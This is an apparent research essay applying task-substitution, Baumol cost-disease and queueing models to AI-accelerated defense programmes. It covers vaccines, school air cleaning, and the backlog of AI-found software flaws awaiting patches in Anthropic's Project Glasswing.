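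The size of this effect is much less certain than its direction. At σ = 0.1 the loss falls to 57 percent, and at σ = 0.5 it rises to 134 percent, meaning productivity would have declined. In separate estimates by industry, the loss ranges from 20 percent in computers to 57 percent in motor vehicles. The results also depend heavily on the history of automation that ChatGPT estimated. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on the machines' advantage in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

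### The evidence for σ = 0.3

Jones and Tonetti support their choice of σ partly with estimates of how easily capital replaces labor. Gechert and colleagues surveyed such estimates and found a mean of 0.3, and two other recent studies that Jones and Tonetti cite found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These figures should be higher than σ between tasks because they reflect two responses to rising wages. Firms adjust the mix of tasks, and they also hand some tasks from people to machines.

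The other support comes from business spending on computers. The share of income in US private business that went to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although the quantity of computing has grown enormously. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, which is what happens when σ is below 1. The same mechanism gives slow tasks a growing share of spending, as Baumol described. If computing were a good substitute for everything else, its falling price should have raised its share. Firms were also giving computers new tasks all this time, which on its own would have raised the computer share. The fall is therefore fairly strong evidence for complements, though it doesn't show whether σ is 0.2 or 0.5.

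Jones and Tonetti have lowered their main value for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Their slides from January 2026 used 0.5, the March version of the paper uses 0.3, and the version that the blogger Bayesian Investor discussed in July uses 0.2. If half of all spending went to tasks that became free, and the freed inputs stayed idle, output would grow by 100 percent with a value of 0.5, 35 percent with 0.3 and 19 percent with 0.2.

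### What free software and free thinking would add

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. Jones told a Stanford audience in May 2026 that infinite software would therefore make the country just 2 percent richer. This holds at σ = 0.5, where the first formula gives a gain roughly equal to software's share of GDP. At σ = 0.3, the gain is 0.9 percent.

The gains from AI could be larger than this calculation suggests, because it covers only the tasks that software does today and leaves out any effect on research. If cheap software enabled machines to drive trucks, the gain would count as automated driving, which has its own, larger cost share.

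The March paper assumes that half of all labor income, or a third of GDP, pays for cognitive tasks that a remote worker could do at a computer. Making all of these tasks free would raise GDP by just under 19 percent at σ = 0.3. Conversable Economist reports a calculation from Jones's summer 2026 article in which cognitive labor makes up 50 percent of all inputs and the gain is again 19 percent. The larger share would increase the gain, but the article also uses a lower σ of 0.2, which offsets the increase.

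Both figures assume that the accountants and programmers whose work has become free do no other work. If they could all move to the remaining work and do it as well as the people already there, the newer calculation would give a GDP 2.4 times as large. In reality, some would slowly retrain as electricians or carers, and many would not. GDP would therefore rise by between 19 and 138 percent, and by closer to 19 percent in the first years.

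### Two simulations of the future

A calculation for a fixed set of free tasks can't show what happens as AI takes on more tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore simulate an economy that spends a fixed share of its output on research. New ideas make machines much more productive and people slightly more so. As better machines take over more tasks, output rises and funds more research. But new ideas become harder to find as the stock of ideas grows, which slows this process.

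In the first simulation, machines keep improving faster than people by the same margin as in private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been without the acceleration. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, at least 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030, approaches 10 percent by 2040, and keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite just before 2060. That is impossible, so growth has by then left the range in which the model makes sense. Figures from May 2026 are higher, with growth in the second simulation reaching 13 percent by 2040.

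The explosion happens only if machines eventually do every essential task. If people must keep even 3 percent of the tasks forever, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve. Jones and Tonetti set that rate at 0.5 percent a year by judgment. But in the first simulation, keeping those tasks makes no visible difference for about 75 years. For anyone preparing for an attack within the next ten years, it is therefore more useful to know which tasks AI will do by then than whether it will someday do them all.

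### Objections to the slow forecasts

Bayesian Investor heard Jones speak and expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. One complaint about the model is its fixed list of tasks, whose long tail is slow to automate. Jones and Tonetti answer that adding new tasks could easily lower output when every task is essential, since each would be one more thing that can go wrong. They represent progress as new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, for example, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. This approach works reasonably well for inventions that make a task easy. It is more awkward for inventions that remove a task, such as a vaccine that needs no freezer and so removes the cold chain, although one can treat these as ways of doing the task at no cost.

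The main disagreement is about speed. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor expects AI to surpass people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, because AI systems now learn skills that carry over from one task to another and robots mostly need ordinary hardware engineering. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, so they would barely show such a change. The second simulation partly reflects this view. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than twenty years after DARPA, the US defense research agency, held a robot race in 2005. One slow case proves little about robots in general, but it shows how long a machine can take to get from a successful demonstration to ordinary use.

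Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once human labor is no longer the bottleneck. This seems wrong, because the CES function treats a scarce task the same way whether it is scarce for lack of people, energy or time. Even if robots staffed every trial site, the immune response would still take two weeks.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti let a single stock of ideas raise productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern. In practice, firms have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. This is the most important objection for defense, since a government can direct research money toward a slow step. But firms had the same reasons between 1950 and 2023, so the measured rate of automation already includes the results of aimed research. For the objection to hold, AI would have to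 make such research more successful than it used to be. Coey thinks it may, by helping scientists find and combine earlier work and choose better experiments. He also doubts that parameters from the past forty years or more will still hold.

Coey also proposes treating AI systems as digital workers, a third input that grows with investment. In Jones and Tonetti's model, an AI that does a person's task already counts as capital that has replaced labor. Digital workers would change the forecast mainly if they could take on many new tasks at once, so their effect again depends on how fast tasks are automated.

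### Substitution within AI research

Later models address one of Coey's objections, that Jones and Tonetti's model can't represent AI research that speeds itself up because it treats all ideas as a single stock. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the same kind of task model to AI research alone, with computing power in place of capital. It divides progress into capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (how much research a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks).

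Tadepalli shows that research can keep accelerating without more computers or researchers only if AI capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Each factor needs a return above 1, meaning that doubling research effort more than doubles that factor's contribution. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both with wide margins of error, and finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49 percent of simulated cases.

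These estimates use σ = 0.61, twice Jones and Tonetti's March value. If computing power were unlimited on half of all research tasks and researchers could concentrate on the other half, the second formula would allow 5.9 times the original output at σ = 0.61 and 2.7 times at σ = 0.3. With everything else unchanged, using σ = 0.3 would lower the return on capability to about 1.9, which is still above 1 and well above the return on efficiency. The return on efficiency does not depend on σ in this model.

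Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and σ could be decisive here. If thinking and experiments are complements, a shortage of chips would soon limit what even a million AI researchers could achieve. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle this in 2025 with data from leading AI companies. Computing power and research labor came out as substitutes in their basic specification, but as complements when they took into account that experiments at the frontier need ever larger models. Because the result depends on the specification, it is weak evidence for either conclusion.

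*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote, lists human judgment, experiments and data among the possible bottlenecks. By its calculations, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Its rough estimate of the actual figure since coding agents arrived is 9 percent, and rising.

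If that figure crosses the threshold, AI would improve much faster at the tasks it can do and would probably take on new ones sooner. But this faster progress alone would not raise σ between those tasks and the rest of a vaccine programme.

### Carrying the models over to defense

None of these papers estimates σ for a defensive programme. The evidence for a value around 0.3 covers capital and labor in whole industries, mostly American ones, over years or decades. Firms can redesign their plants and train new staff in that time, but they mostly can't in a six-month emergency, so σ is probably lower then. Freed inputs are also more likely to stay idle, because a protein designer, for example, can't be running a filling line by next month.

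Long-term preparation leaves more room to shift resources between tasks, at least money. Suppose a preparedness programme spends 20 percent of its budget on design (an invented figure) and AI makes design free. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, the programme produces 10 percent more when the savings leave its budget, for example because the treasury takes them back. It produces 38 percent more when the savings go to trials, factories and delivery, provided these can expand without becoming more expensive. How a finance ministry uses the savings could therefore matter more than how good the AI is.

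Cost shares can also understate how much a task delays protection. In both formulas, s is a task's share of costs, assuming that competitive markets set the prices. Regulatory review costs little next to a trial with 30,000 people, yet no one may distribute a dose until the review ends. The formulas can help estimate how much protection a budget buys, but the relevant share for the date of the first dose is still a task's share of the time on the critical path. A growth model also counts output whenever it arrives, whereas protection loses much of its value if it arrives after the attack. Jones himself warns that the harms from AI may come sooner than the large gains.

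The most important choice in applying the model is what Y stands for, because σ depends on it. If Y is finished doses, σ is close to zero, because a dose needs its active ingredient, a vial and a person to inject it, and extra vials can't make up for a shortage of the other two. If Y is the number of people protected from a respiratory virus, σ may well be above 1, because vaccines, masks and air cleaning can partly replace one another. An economist would put one CES function inside another, with a low σ for the steps within each protection and a higher one between protections. In such a model, however much AI sped up the first step of every protection, the later steps would still limit output. AI could make up for shortages in other protections by speeding up every step of a single one, from design to delivery, enough to make it abundant.

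## Why the slow steps take a growing share of the budget

As computing became cheaper, computers' share of US income fell and the share going to everything else rose. Likewise, if analysis becomes cheap, a defensive programme will spend most of its money on the remaining work. That work does not necessarily become more expensive, and Baumol's 1967 model helps distinguish a larger share of spending from a higher cost.

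### Baumol's two sectors

Baumol's model has a slow sector and a fast one, and labor is the only cost. A worker in the slow sector always produces the same amount, a. A worker in the fast sector produces b at first, and this grows at a constant rate r. With L₁ workers in the slow sector and L₂ in the fast one, the outputs at time t are

Y₁ = aL₁ and Y₂ = bL₂e^(rt)

Both sectors pay the same wage, which Baumol let grow as fast as productivity in the fast sector, so that W = W₀e^(rt). The cost of one unit is the wage divided by a worker's output:

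slow sector: W₀e^(rt)/a

fast sector: W₀e^(rt)/(be^(rt)) = W₀/b

The fast sector's unit cost stays constant, while the slow sector's rises without limit. Dividing the slow sector's unit cost by the fast sector's gives be^(rt)/a. The wage cancels out, so the slow sector's product becomes more expensive relative to the fast sector's whatever happens to wages.

The effect on spending depends on the buyers. If they always spend the same share of their money on each product, they buy less and less from the slow sector relative to the fast one. Baumol's extreme example was the stately home, which had become too expensive to run even for many wealthy people. He expected amateurs to take over other slow work, such as pottery and acting, at some risk to quality.

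If buyers instead insist on the same ratio of quantities, workers have to move to the slow sector. Its share of all workers, which in this model is also its share of all spending, is

slow sector's share = Ke^(rt)/(1 + Ke^(rt))

where K is the initial ratio of slow-sector to fast-sector workers. Suppose the sectors start out equal and r is 2 percent a year. The slow sector's share rises from 50 percent to 73 percent after 50 years and 88 percent after 100. Growth in total output falls from 1 percent a year to 0.24 percent, because ever fewer people work where productivity is rising.

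If productivity grows 2 percent a year, it takes about 115 years to rise tenfold. AI might produce the same rise in some kinds of analysis within a few years, so a shift in spending that Baumol expected to take generations could happen within one budget cycle.

### Nordhaus's test on American industries

Nordhaus (2006), in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested these predictions on US data from 1948 to 2001. He compared up to 67 industries and gave most weight to 28 industry groups whose output is relatively easy to measure. The figures below come from the version he published in 2008. They show how industries differed, on average, for each extra percentage point of annual productivity growth.

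| Annual growth in | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Price | −0.97 |
| Quantity produced | +0.76 |
| Revenue | −0.21 to −0.28 |
| Hours worked | −0.26 |

Prices behaved almost exactly as Baumol predicted, so buyers received nearly all the gains from better technology. Wages grew at much the same pace whether or not an industry's productivity grew, as the model assumes.

The evidence that slow industries take a growing share of spending is only marginally significant, and much weaker than the evidence that their prices rise. When a product became 1 percent more expensive, buyers bought about 0.7 percent less of it. Within manufacturing, industries with faster productivity growth even added hours of work, probably because foreign trade makes buyers more sensitive to price.

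### A worked example

Suppose a programme to put air cleaners in schools spends 50 on analysis, such as working out which device each room needs, and 50 on installation. Both costs are entirely wages. AI then makes analysis ten times as productive, and the programme still equips the same number of schools.

| | Analysis | Installation | Total | Installation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
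| Wages rise by 50% | 7.5 | 75 | 82.5 | 91% |
| Wages stay the same | 5 | 50 | 55 | 91% |
| Wages fall by 20% | 4 | 40 | 44 | 91% |

Installation's share rises to 91 percent in every case because productivity rose only in the other task and the quantities stayed the same. Installation costs more only if wages rise. A finance minister who sees its share jump from 50 to 91 percent may suspect the installers of waste, even if they now charge a fifth less. The whole programme becomes cheaper in all three cases, and wages would have to rise by 82 percent to bring it back to its original cost.

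The share is the same in all three cases because the programme in the example pays for its analysis in wages. If it instead bought analysis as computing time at a fixed cost of 5, installation would take 94 percent of the budget with rising wages and 89 percent with falling ones.

The assumption that quantities stay steady matters much more. With analysis this cheap, the programme might study every room in detail instead of a sample. If it responded to prices like the average buyer in Nordhaus's data, it would buy about five times as much analysis, and installation's share would rise to only about 67 percent. This extrapolation is rough because Nordhaus compared whole industries, and no price in his data fell tenfold overnight. But a programme can run out of uses for extra analysis, since repeated studies of the same classroom don't protect anyone until someone installs the device.

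### Will wages rise?

The cost of the slow steps therefore depends on wages, and economists disagree about what happens to wages once AI can do most work. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers an economy in which AI can do every valuable task, including physical ones, given enough computing power. He distinguishes supplementary tasks from essential ones, such as logistics, science and national security, without which growth stalls. As computing power grows, machines take over at least part of every essential task, and a worker's wage settles at the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. For example, if machines can do an hour of an electrician's work for $40, nobody will pay an electrician much more than that, however rich the economy becomes.

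Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. A representative group of them could always work separately without AI and produce what they produced before, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least that much. Any particular worker could still earn less. The argument also fails if the group needs land, energy or other scarce inputs that the AI economy also uses.

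The path to that outcome matters more to anyone planning a defense in the next decade. Total wages rise smoothly if computing power is the scarce factor, but wages move in jumps if AI's abilities are. People who do essential work that machines can't yet do may earn a large premium until machines learn the last of their tasks. Electricians and nurses, for example, could well be expensive to hire for some years and then suddenly become much cheaper.

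Two other papers bear on how long such a premium might last. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), pay for work that is too unpredictable to automate must rise with economy-wide productivity until a breakthrough lets machines do it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds that physical tasks may need so much computing power that people keep doing them for a long time.

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, expect pressure in the opposite direction, because AI takes over work that can be done remotely and the displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. In their main simulation, wages first rise, because cheap intelligence makes the economy more productive, and then fall as the crowding gets worse. If the stock of AI capital doubles every six months, wages instead rise throughout automation. The model lets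 workers move freely between the two kinds of work, but an accountant needs years of training to become an electrician, so the crowding would reach skilled trades late.

Korinek and Suh find in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that wages could rise forever if automation is slow enough, but would collapse if machines took over every task. Wages could also fall before then if automation outpaced investment and left too many workers for the remaining jobs.

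Historical evidence suggests that automation will raise wages. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that further automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialized countries they studied. They also attribute 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to labor's falling share of output. But Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, point out that wages have tended to fall where automation removed workers' most expert tasks. They doubt that moving from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers.

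None of these papers forecasts pay for the trades that a defensive programme needs. Over the next few years, pay in those trades seems more likely to rise than fall, because AI is taking over desk work first and retraining is slow, though the average wage might fall in the meantime. If installers' wages rose by 50 percent and analysts' fell by 20 percent, installation would account for 75 of the school programme's total cost of 79, or 95 percent.

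### Whether a richer society can pay

Baumol was not alarmed by rising costs. He wrote in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, that slow services "will never become unaffordable to society". The productivity growth that raises wages also raises incomes, so people can buy more of these services and more of everything else, as his book *The Cost Disease* explains in a passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's article of the same name. The introduction to Baumol (1995), a paper on British health care, calls it a "fiscal illusion" to think that a growing economy can't afford higher taxes for public services.

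In a projection on NYU Stern's website, Baumol has health care in the United States rising from 15 percent of the average person's income in 2005 to 62 percent in 2105. But if incomes grow by 2 percent a year (an assumed rate), they will be 7.2 times as high by then, and the remaining 38 percent will buy more than three times as much of everything else as 85 percent did in 2005.

The school programme becomes even more affordable. If wages and incomes both rise by 50 percent, its cost falls from 100 to 82.5, a 45 percent fall relative to income.

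It is less certain that the government will pay for pandemic defenses. Families decide for themselves to spend more on a doctor, but a legislature sets the budget for these defenses, and voters rarely notice an outbreak that didn't happen. The recent closure of major US preparedness programs shows that such spending can fall even while a country's income grows.

Cheap analysis can make this worse if the treasury takes the savings. Just after the change, before wages rise, the school programme costs 55. If its budget stays at 100, wages can grow by 2 percent a year above inflation for thirty years before the money runs short. If the treasury cuts the budget to 55 and then raises it only with inflation, the same wage growth leaves the programme able to equip 18 percent fewer schools annually after ten years and 33 percent fewer after twenty.

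Baumol described a similar budget problem in American cities in 1967. A city that keeps raising its taxes drives away the people and firms that pay them, so he favored a proposal for the federal government to provide the money. National governments can raise taxes further, since moving abroad is harder than moving to the suburbs, but their revenue may still grow more slowly than the economy.

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, estimate how far it might lag in the European Union, where governments tax labor more heavily than capital. In their main scenario, machines take over a further 5 percent of all tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services such as health care and education, and tax rates stay the same. The results depend on how governments respond:

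| | Services grow with demand | Services stay at their old quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in total output | 12% | 14% |
| Change in the deficit before interest, as a share of output | Up by almost 1 point | Down by 1.5 points |

The deficit grows almost entirely because income shifts from wages to capital, which is taxed more lightly. The Baumol effect adds less than 0.1 point, partly because the scenario assumes modest automation, whereas the school programme has a tenfold gap between its two tasks. Public services could grow by 7.3 percent without increasing the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3 percent.

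The economy in this scenario could afford the extra services, but existing taxes would not pay for all of them. The shortfall is larger for a country that relies on foreign capital, because some of the income from automation is not taxed there. If foreign investors supply all the additional capital, the deficit grows even when the quantity of services stays the same. The study does not cover defense, which would have to compete with hospitals and schools for the same limited revenue.

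Baumol's reassurance also concerns society as a whole. As The Incidental Economist notes, he worried that the gains might go mostly to the richest 1 percent, making the slow services harder for many people to afford. Thompson and colleagues raise the related concern that the owners of AI systems could gain so much political power that income is no longer shared as the models assume. Public protection would then depend on whether those owners agreed to pay for it.

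### Competition with data centers

Installation can also become more expensive because AI companies are buying the same labor and equipment. Data centers need electricians, transformers and grid connections, and so do vaccine plants, hospitals and schools that install air cleaning. The resulting price increases look like the Baumol effect, but they come from competition for these inputs and can happen even while wages are falling.

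Suppose that, of the 50 the school programme spends on installation, 30 goes to labor and 20 to electrical equipment. Wages fall by 20 percent, but demand from data centers doubles the price of the equipment. Labor now costs 24 and equipment 40, so installation costs 64, which is 28 percent more than before.

Restrepo allows for this exception in his argument about wages, where people who want to carry on without AI must compete with the AI economy for scarce inputs. He expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Thompson and colleagues are less confident, and think scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth even after machines can do all human work.

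Comparing wages across occupations helps tell the two causes apart. The Baumol effect raises pay for nurses as well as electricians, because it works through the general wage level. If electricians' pay rises much faster than nurses', competition from data centers is a more likely explanation, though a shortage of apprentices could also cause this.

A larger budget can make up for a general rise in wages and buy the same number of installations as before. If transformers are scarce, though, the extra money may only move one hospital ahead of another in the queue, and the total number of installations stays the same until manufacturers expand. A government can give protective projects priority over data centers, but some of those data centers may be running the AI that made the analysis cheap.

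## When software flaws are found faster than they are fixed

Software repairs have to wait for skilled people to make and check them, even though they require no new physical equipment. Anthropic is trying to find security flaws in important software before attackers do. Its update on that effort, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that progress used to depend on how quickly people could find new flaws, but now depends on how quickly they can verify, report and patch the flaws that AI finds.

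### One flaw, six steps

The update's main example is a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Claude Mythos Preview, the AI model behind the project, found the flaw and built a working attack on it. A criminal could have used the attack to run a fake bank website that looked genuine. Somebody then had to confirm the finding and report it to the programmers who maintain wolfSSL. They had patched the flaw by late May, but a device running the old version stays vulnerable until its manufacturer adopts the new one and its owner installs the update.

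| Step | Who does it | What we know about its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A researcher or an AI model | Several companies now find flaws over ten times as fast |
| Confirm | Usually an outside security firm | Firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 findings by November 2026 |
| Report | The firm or Anthropic | Some confirmed flaws wait because nobody has time to report them |
| Repair | The maintainers | Two weeks on average for a serious flaw |
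| Release | The maintainers, then makers of products that contain the code | By convention, details stay secret for up to 90 days after discovery |
| Install | Whoever runs the software | A median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to use |

Finding flaws has sped up more than any other step in defending software. AI models found under 20 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

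The installation figure mostly describes the period before this change. The credit-rating company Moody's based it on February 2026 data about flaws made public over the previous two years (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The two-week average for repairs is more recent but probably too low. Anthropic gave that average in May, when maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, so the average left out many slower repairs that were still unfinished.

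Taken at face value, two weeks of repair and 87 days of installation add up to 101 days. If AI wrote every repair instantly, the two steps together would be only 1.16 times faster. Halving the installation time instead would make them 1.76 times faster.

### How a backlog grows

Amdahl's law describes a single flaw moving through the steps. When thousands arrive at once, each must also wait for the others. If 1,000 flaws a month reach maintainers who can repair 300, the backlog grows by 700 a month and reaches 8,400 after a year. If a better AI model doubles discovery while repairs stay at 300, the backlog grows by 1,700 a month.

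Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, connects the length of a queue to the time spent in it:

items waiting = arrival rate × average wait

By Little's law, a project that receives and resolves 300 reports a month, and takes two months on average to resolve each one, will have about 600 open at any time. A long list of open reports therefore doesn't prove that a project is falling behind. The law holds regardless of the order in which people handle reports or how irregularly they arrive, as long as reports are resolved as fast as they come in over the long run.

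If 1,000 reports arrive each month and maintainers fix 300, the backlog grows by 700 a month and reaches 8,400 after a year. If the maintainers work in order of arrival, a report that comes in at the end of that year waits 28 months, and one that comes in a month later waits about 30. Dividing the backlog by the arrival rate would give a wait of 8.4 months, but that method works only when the queue is stable.

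Finding more flaws can even reduce the number that get repaired. Suppose a volunteer has 40 hours a month, needs two hours to check a report and ten to repair a real flaw, and checks every report before starting any repairs. With ten reports a month, the volunteer has time for two repairs, but with twenty, checking takes all 40 hours and leaves no time for repairs.

Sorting by severity helps if few flaws are urgent. If only 200 of the 1,000 monthly flaws were urgent, maintainers could repair those promptly and let the rest pile up. This depends on reliable ratings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Anthropic's Claude models and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. By Claude's ratings, 915 of the 1,000 flaws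 would be urgent, so sorting would achieve very little. Even by the maintainers' ratings, 513 would be urgent, more than the 300 they could repair.

### Project Glasswing's record

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 and gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview. In the first month or so, the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws, mostly in their own software. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can't measure this part of the project, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products without reporting to a public list. The public record covers only open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain.

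Anthropic (2026) publishes that record as a dashboard with summary totals and a ledger of individual findings. On November 2, the dashboard listed 5,087 reports to maintainers in 680 projects, and 629 patches. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) draws a harsher conclusion from the ledger, which listed only 217 flaws as "fixed", 15 more than in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, by the same count, maintainers had received another 4,866 flaws that were not listed as fixed.

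The two counts are almost identical for reports but differ for repairs. The dashboard's 629 patches are all those that Anthropic knows maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report. In September, Garrity noted a similar gap, with 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. The dashboard then gained 208 patches in the two months when the ledger gained 15. Repairs therefore probably didn't stall in the autumn, contrary to VulnCheck's conclusion. More likely, the ledger's status labels are out of date. Both companies have an interest in the result, since Anthropic is measuring its own project and VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

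The queue is growing even by the more generous count. A message archived by Openwall (2026), which hosts an open-source security mailing list, preserves the dashboard's figures from May.

| | May 22 | November 2 | Average change per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +650 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | +100 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | +550 |

At 100 patches a month, the flaws already reported would take nearly four years to clear.

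Recent reports make this look worse than it is. More than half of the reports in the November ledger were not there in early September, so maintainers had had many of them for less than the customary 90 days. Anthropic updates the ledger in batches, though, so some of these reports were made well before they appeared in it. The reports from May give a fairer test, since they were all more than five months old by November. Even if all 629 patches were for reports from May, 61 percent of those reports would still have had no patch.

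Some of those reports never needed a fix. About 70 percent of the reports from May had gone to maintainers without an independent check, and Anthropic later removed many duplicates from its totals. The ledger lists 1,654 duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as repeats of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck instead takes them as a sign that other people find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Garrity's count of 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them is better evidence for that point.

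Checking takes up a lot of the available time. Outside firms judged 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that figure includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analyzed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine still awaited a verdict. Results from one project can't establish an error rate for 680 projects, but they show that a bug can be real without being worth repairing. According to Cornelißen, curl now takes reports of low and medium severity only as public posts because so many reports are arriving from all sources.

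Anthropic responded to its shortage of reviewers with *OSS Scanner*, which sends reports straight from the model to projects that sign up. Projects with spare staff avoid a wait of weeks or months. At other projects, the volunteers who write the repairs would also have to check the reports, a job paid reviewers would otherwise do. Anthropic says the service is meant for projects that already keep up with their verified reports.

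### Organizations that repair their own code

Repairs go much faster when the people who find a flaw also control the code. Anthropic's Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's software and proposes fixes, helped customers patch over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Over several months, open-source maintainers patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies repairing their own code without going through volunteers and a formal disclosure process. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model.

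Repair is slow in these cases because it depends on a few unpaid people who have other work to do. A large company can expand repair considerably. Microsoft fixed a record 1,413 flaws in October 2026, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*.

Better checking might help volunteers too. Cornelißen's own service reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. He attributes this to the proof that accompanies each report. The projects averaged eight reports each, close to Glasswing's 7.5, so the number of reports alone doesn't explain Glasswing's low repair rate. But his service may have chosen projects with more active maintainers, and 15 projects are a small sample.

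### Getting repairs installed

A patch doesn't protect a system until someone installs it. In Moody's data, half of the flaws that attackers were known to use were still open after 87 days. The median for other flaws was 107 days, so evidence of real attacks sped up fixes by only about three weeks. Verizon found that organizations had fully fixed just 26 percent of the known exploited flaws detected in their systems, according to Sultan (2026), in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*.

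*Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports data from the security company Detectify on 1,293 firms, where between 86 and 97 percent of the open serious flaws were over 90 days old. A snapshot like this overstates how often repairs are slow, because the flaws that stay open longest are the most likely to be in it. Suppose a company finds ten flaws a day and closes nine of them after ten days and the tenth after 1,000 days. By Little's law, 90 quick ones and 1,000 slow ones are open on an average day. About 83 percent of all open flaws are then over 90 days old, although the company closes nine out of ten within ten days.

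Programmers usually have to repair flaws one by one, but an administrator can install hundreds of repairs in a single update. Microsoft's 1,413 fixes, for example, did not require 1,413 installations on each computer. Larger updates can therefore clear more flaws per month, but they do not shorten the delay before each update, and they may lengthen it because an organization has more changes to test.

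The programming language PHP, which runs about 70 percent of the websites whose server language is known, illustrates the whole sequence from discovering a flaw to installing the repair. On October 21, 2026, the project released repairs for two critical flaws that could let outsiders run their own code on a server. *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, traces early signs of one of them to follow-up work on a 2024 audit funded by the German government's Sovereign Tech Agency. The repair needed deep expertise and hard choices about compatibility with third-party extensions. The PHP Foundation blamed part of the delay on a lack of resources and weak decision-making. After the release, hosting companies, product vendors and public institutions still had to install the new version, which PHP's developers generally can't do for them.

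### When a clue is enough to attack

Finding a flaw can leave people less safe if the repair takes too long. An unknown flaw is dangerous only if an attacker discovers it independently. Once defenders know of it, information about the flaw can also leak to attackers through a conversation, a change in public code, an official warning or the patch itself.

AI agents need much less information to exploit a flaw than human attackers did. Anil Madhavapeddy, a maintainer of the programming language OCaml, tested this on a flaw that had no public patch yet. He reports that his agents found an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison concludes that open-source projects can't keep relying on embargoes, the agreed periods of secrecy in which maintainers prepare a repair. Madhavapeddy's remedy is to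 patch and release much faster (InfoQ, *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026). His test is a single case, run by an expert who knew the software well, though attackers can be experts too.

Some clues to software flaws stay public for a long time. In the interview *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) discusses projects that fix a flaw in their development code but forget to add the fix to the version people use. Anyone can see the change, and it is often labeled as a security fix. Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, scanned public projects for such gaps and says he got thousands of results. He blames small teams that concentrate on new features and handle releases manually. Defenders could use the same kind of scan to find and close these gaps.

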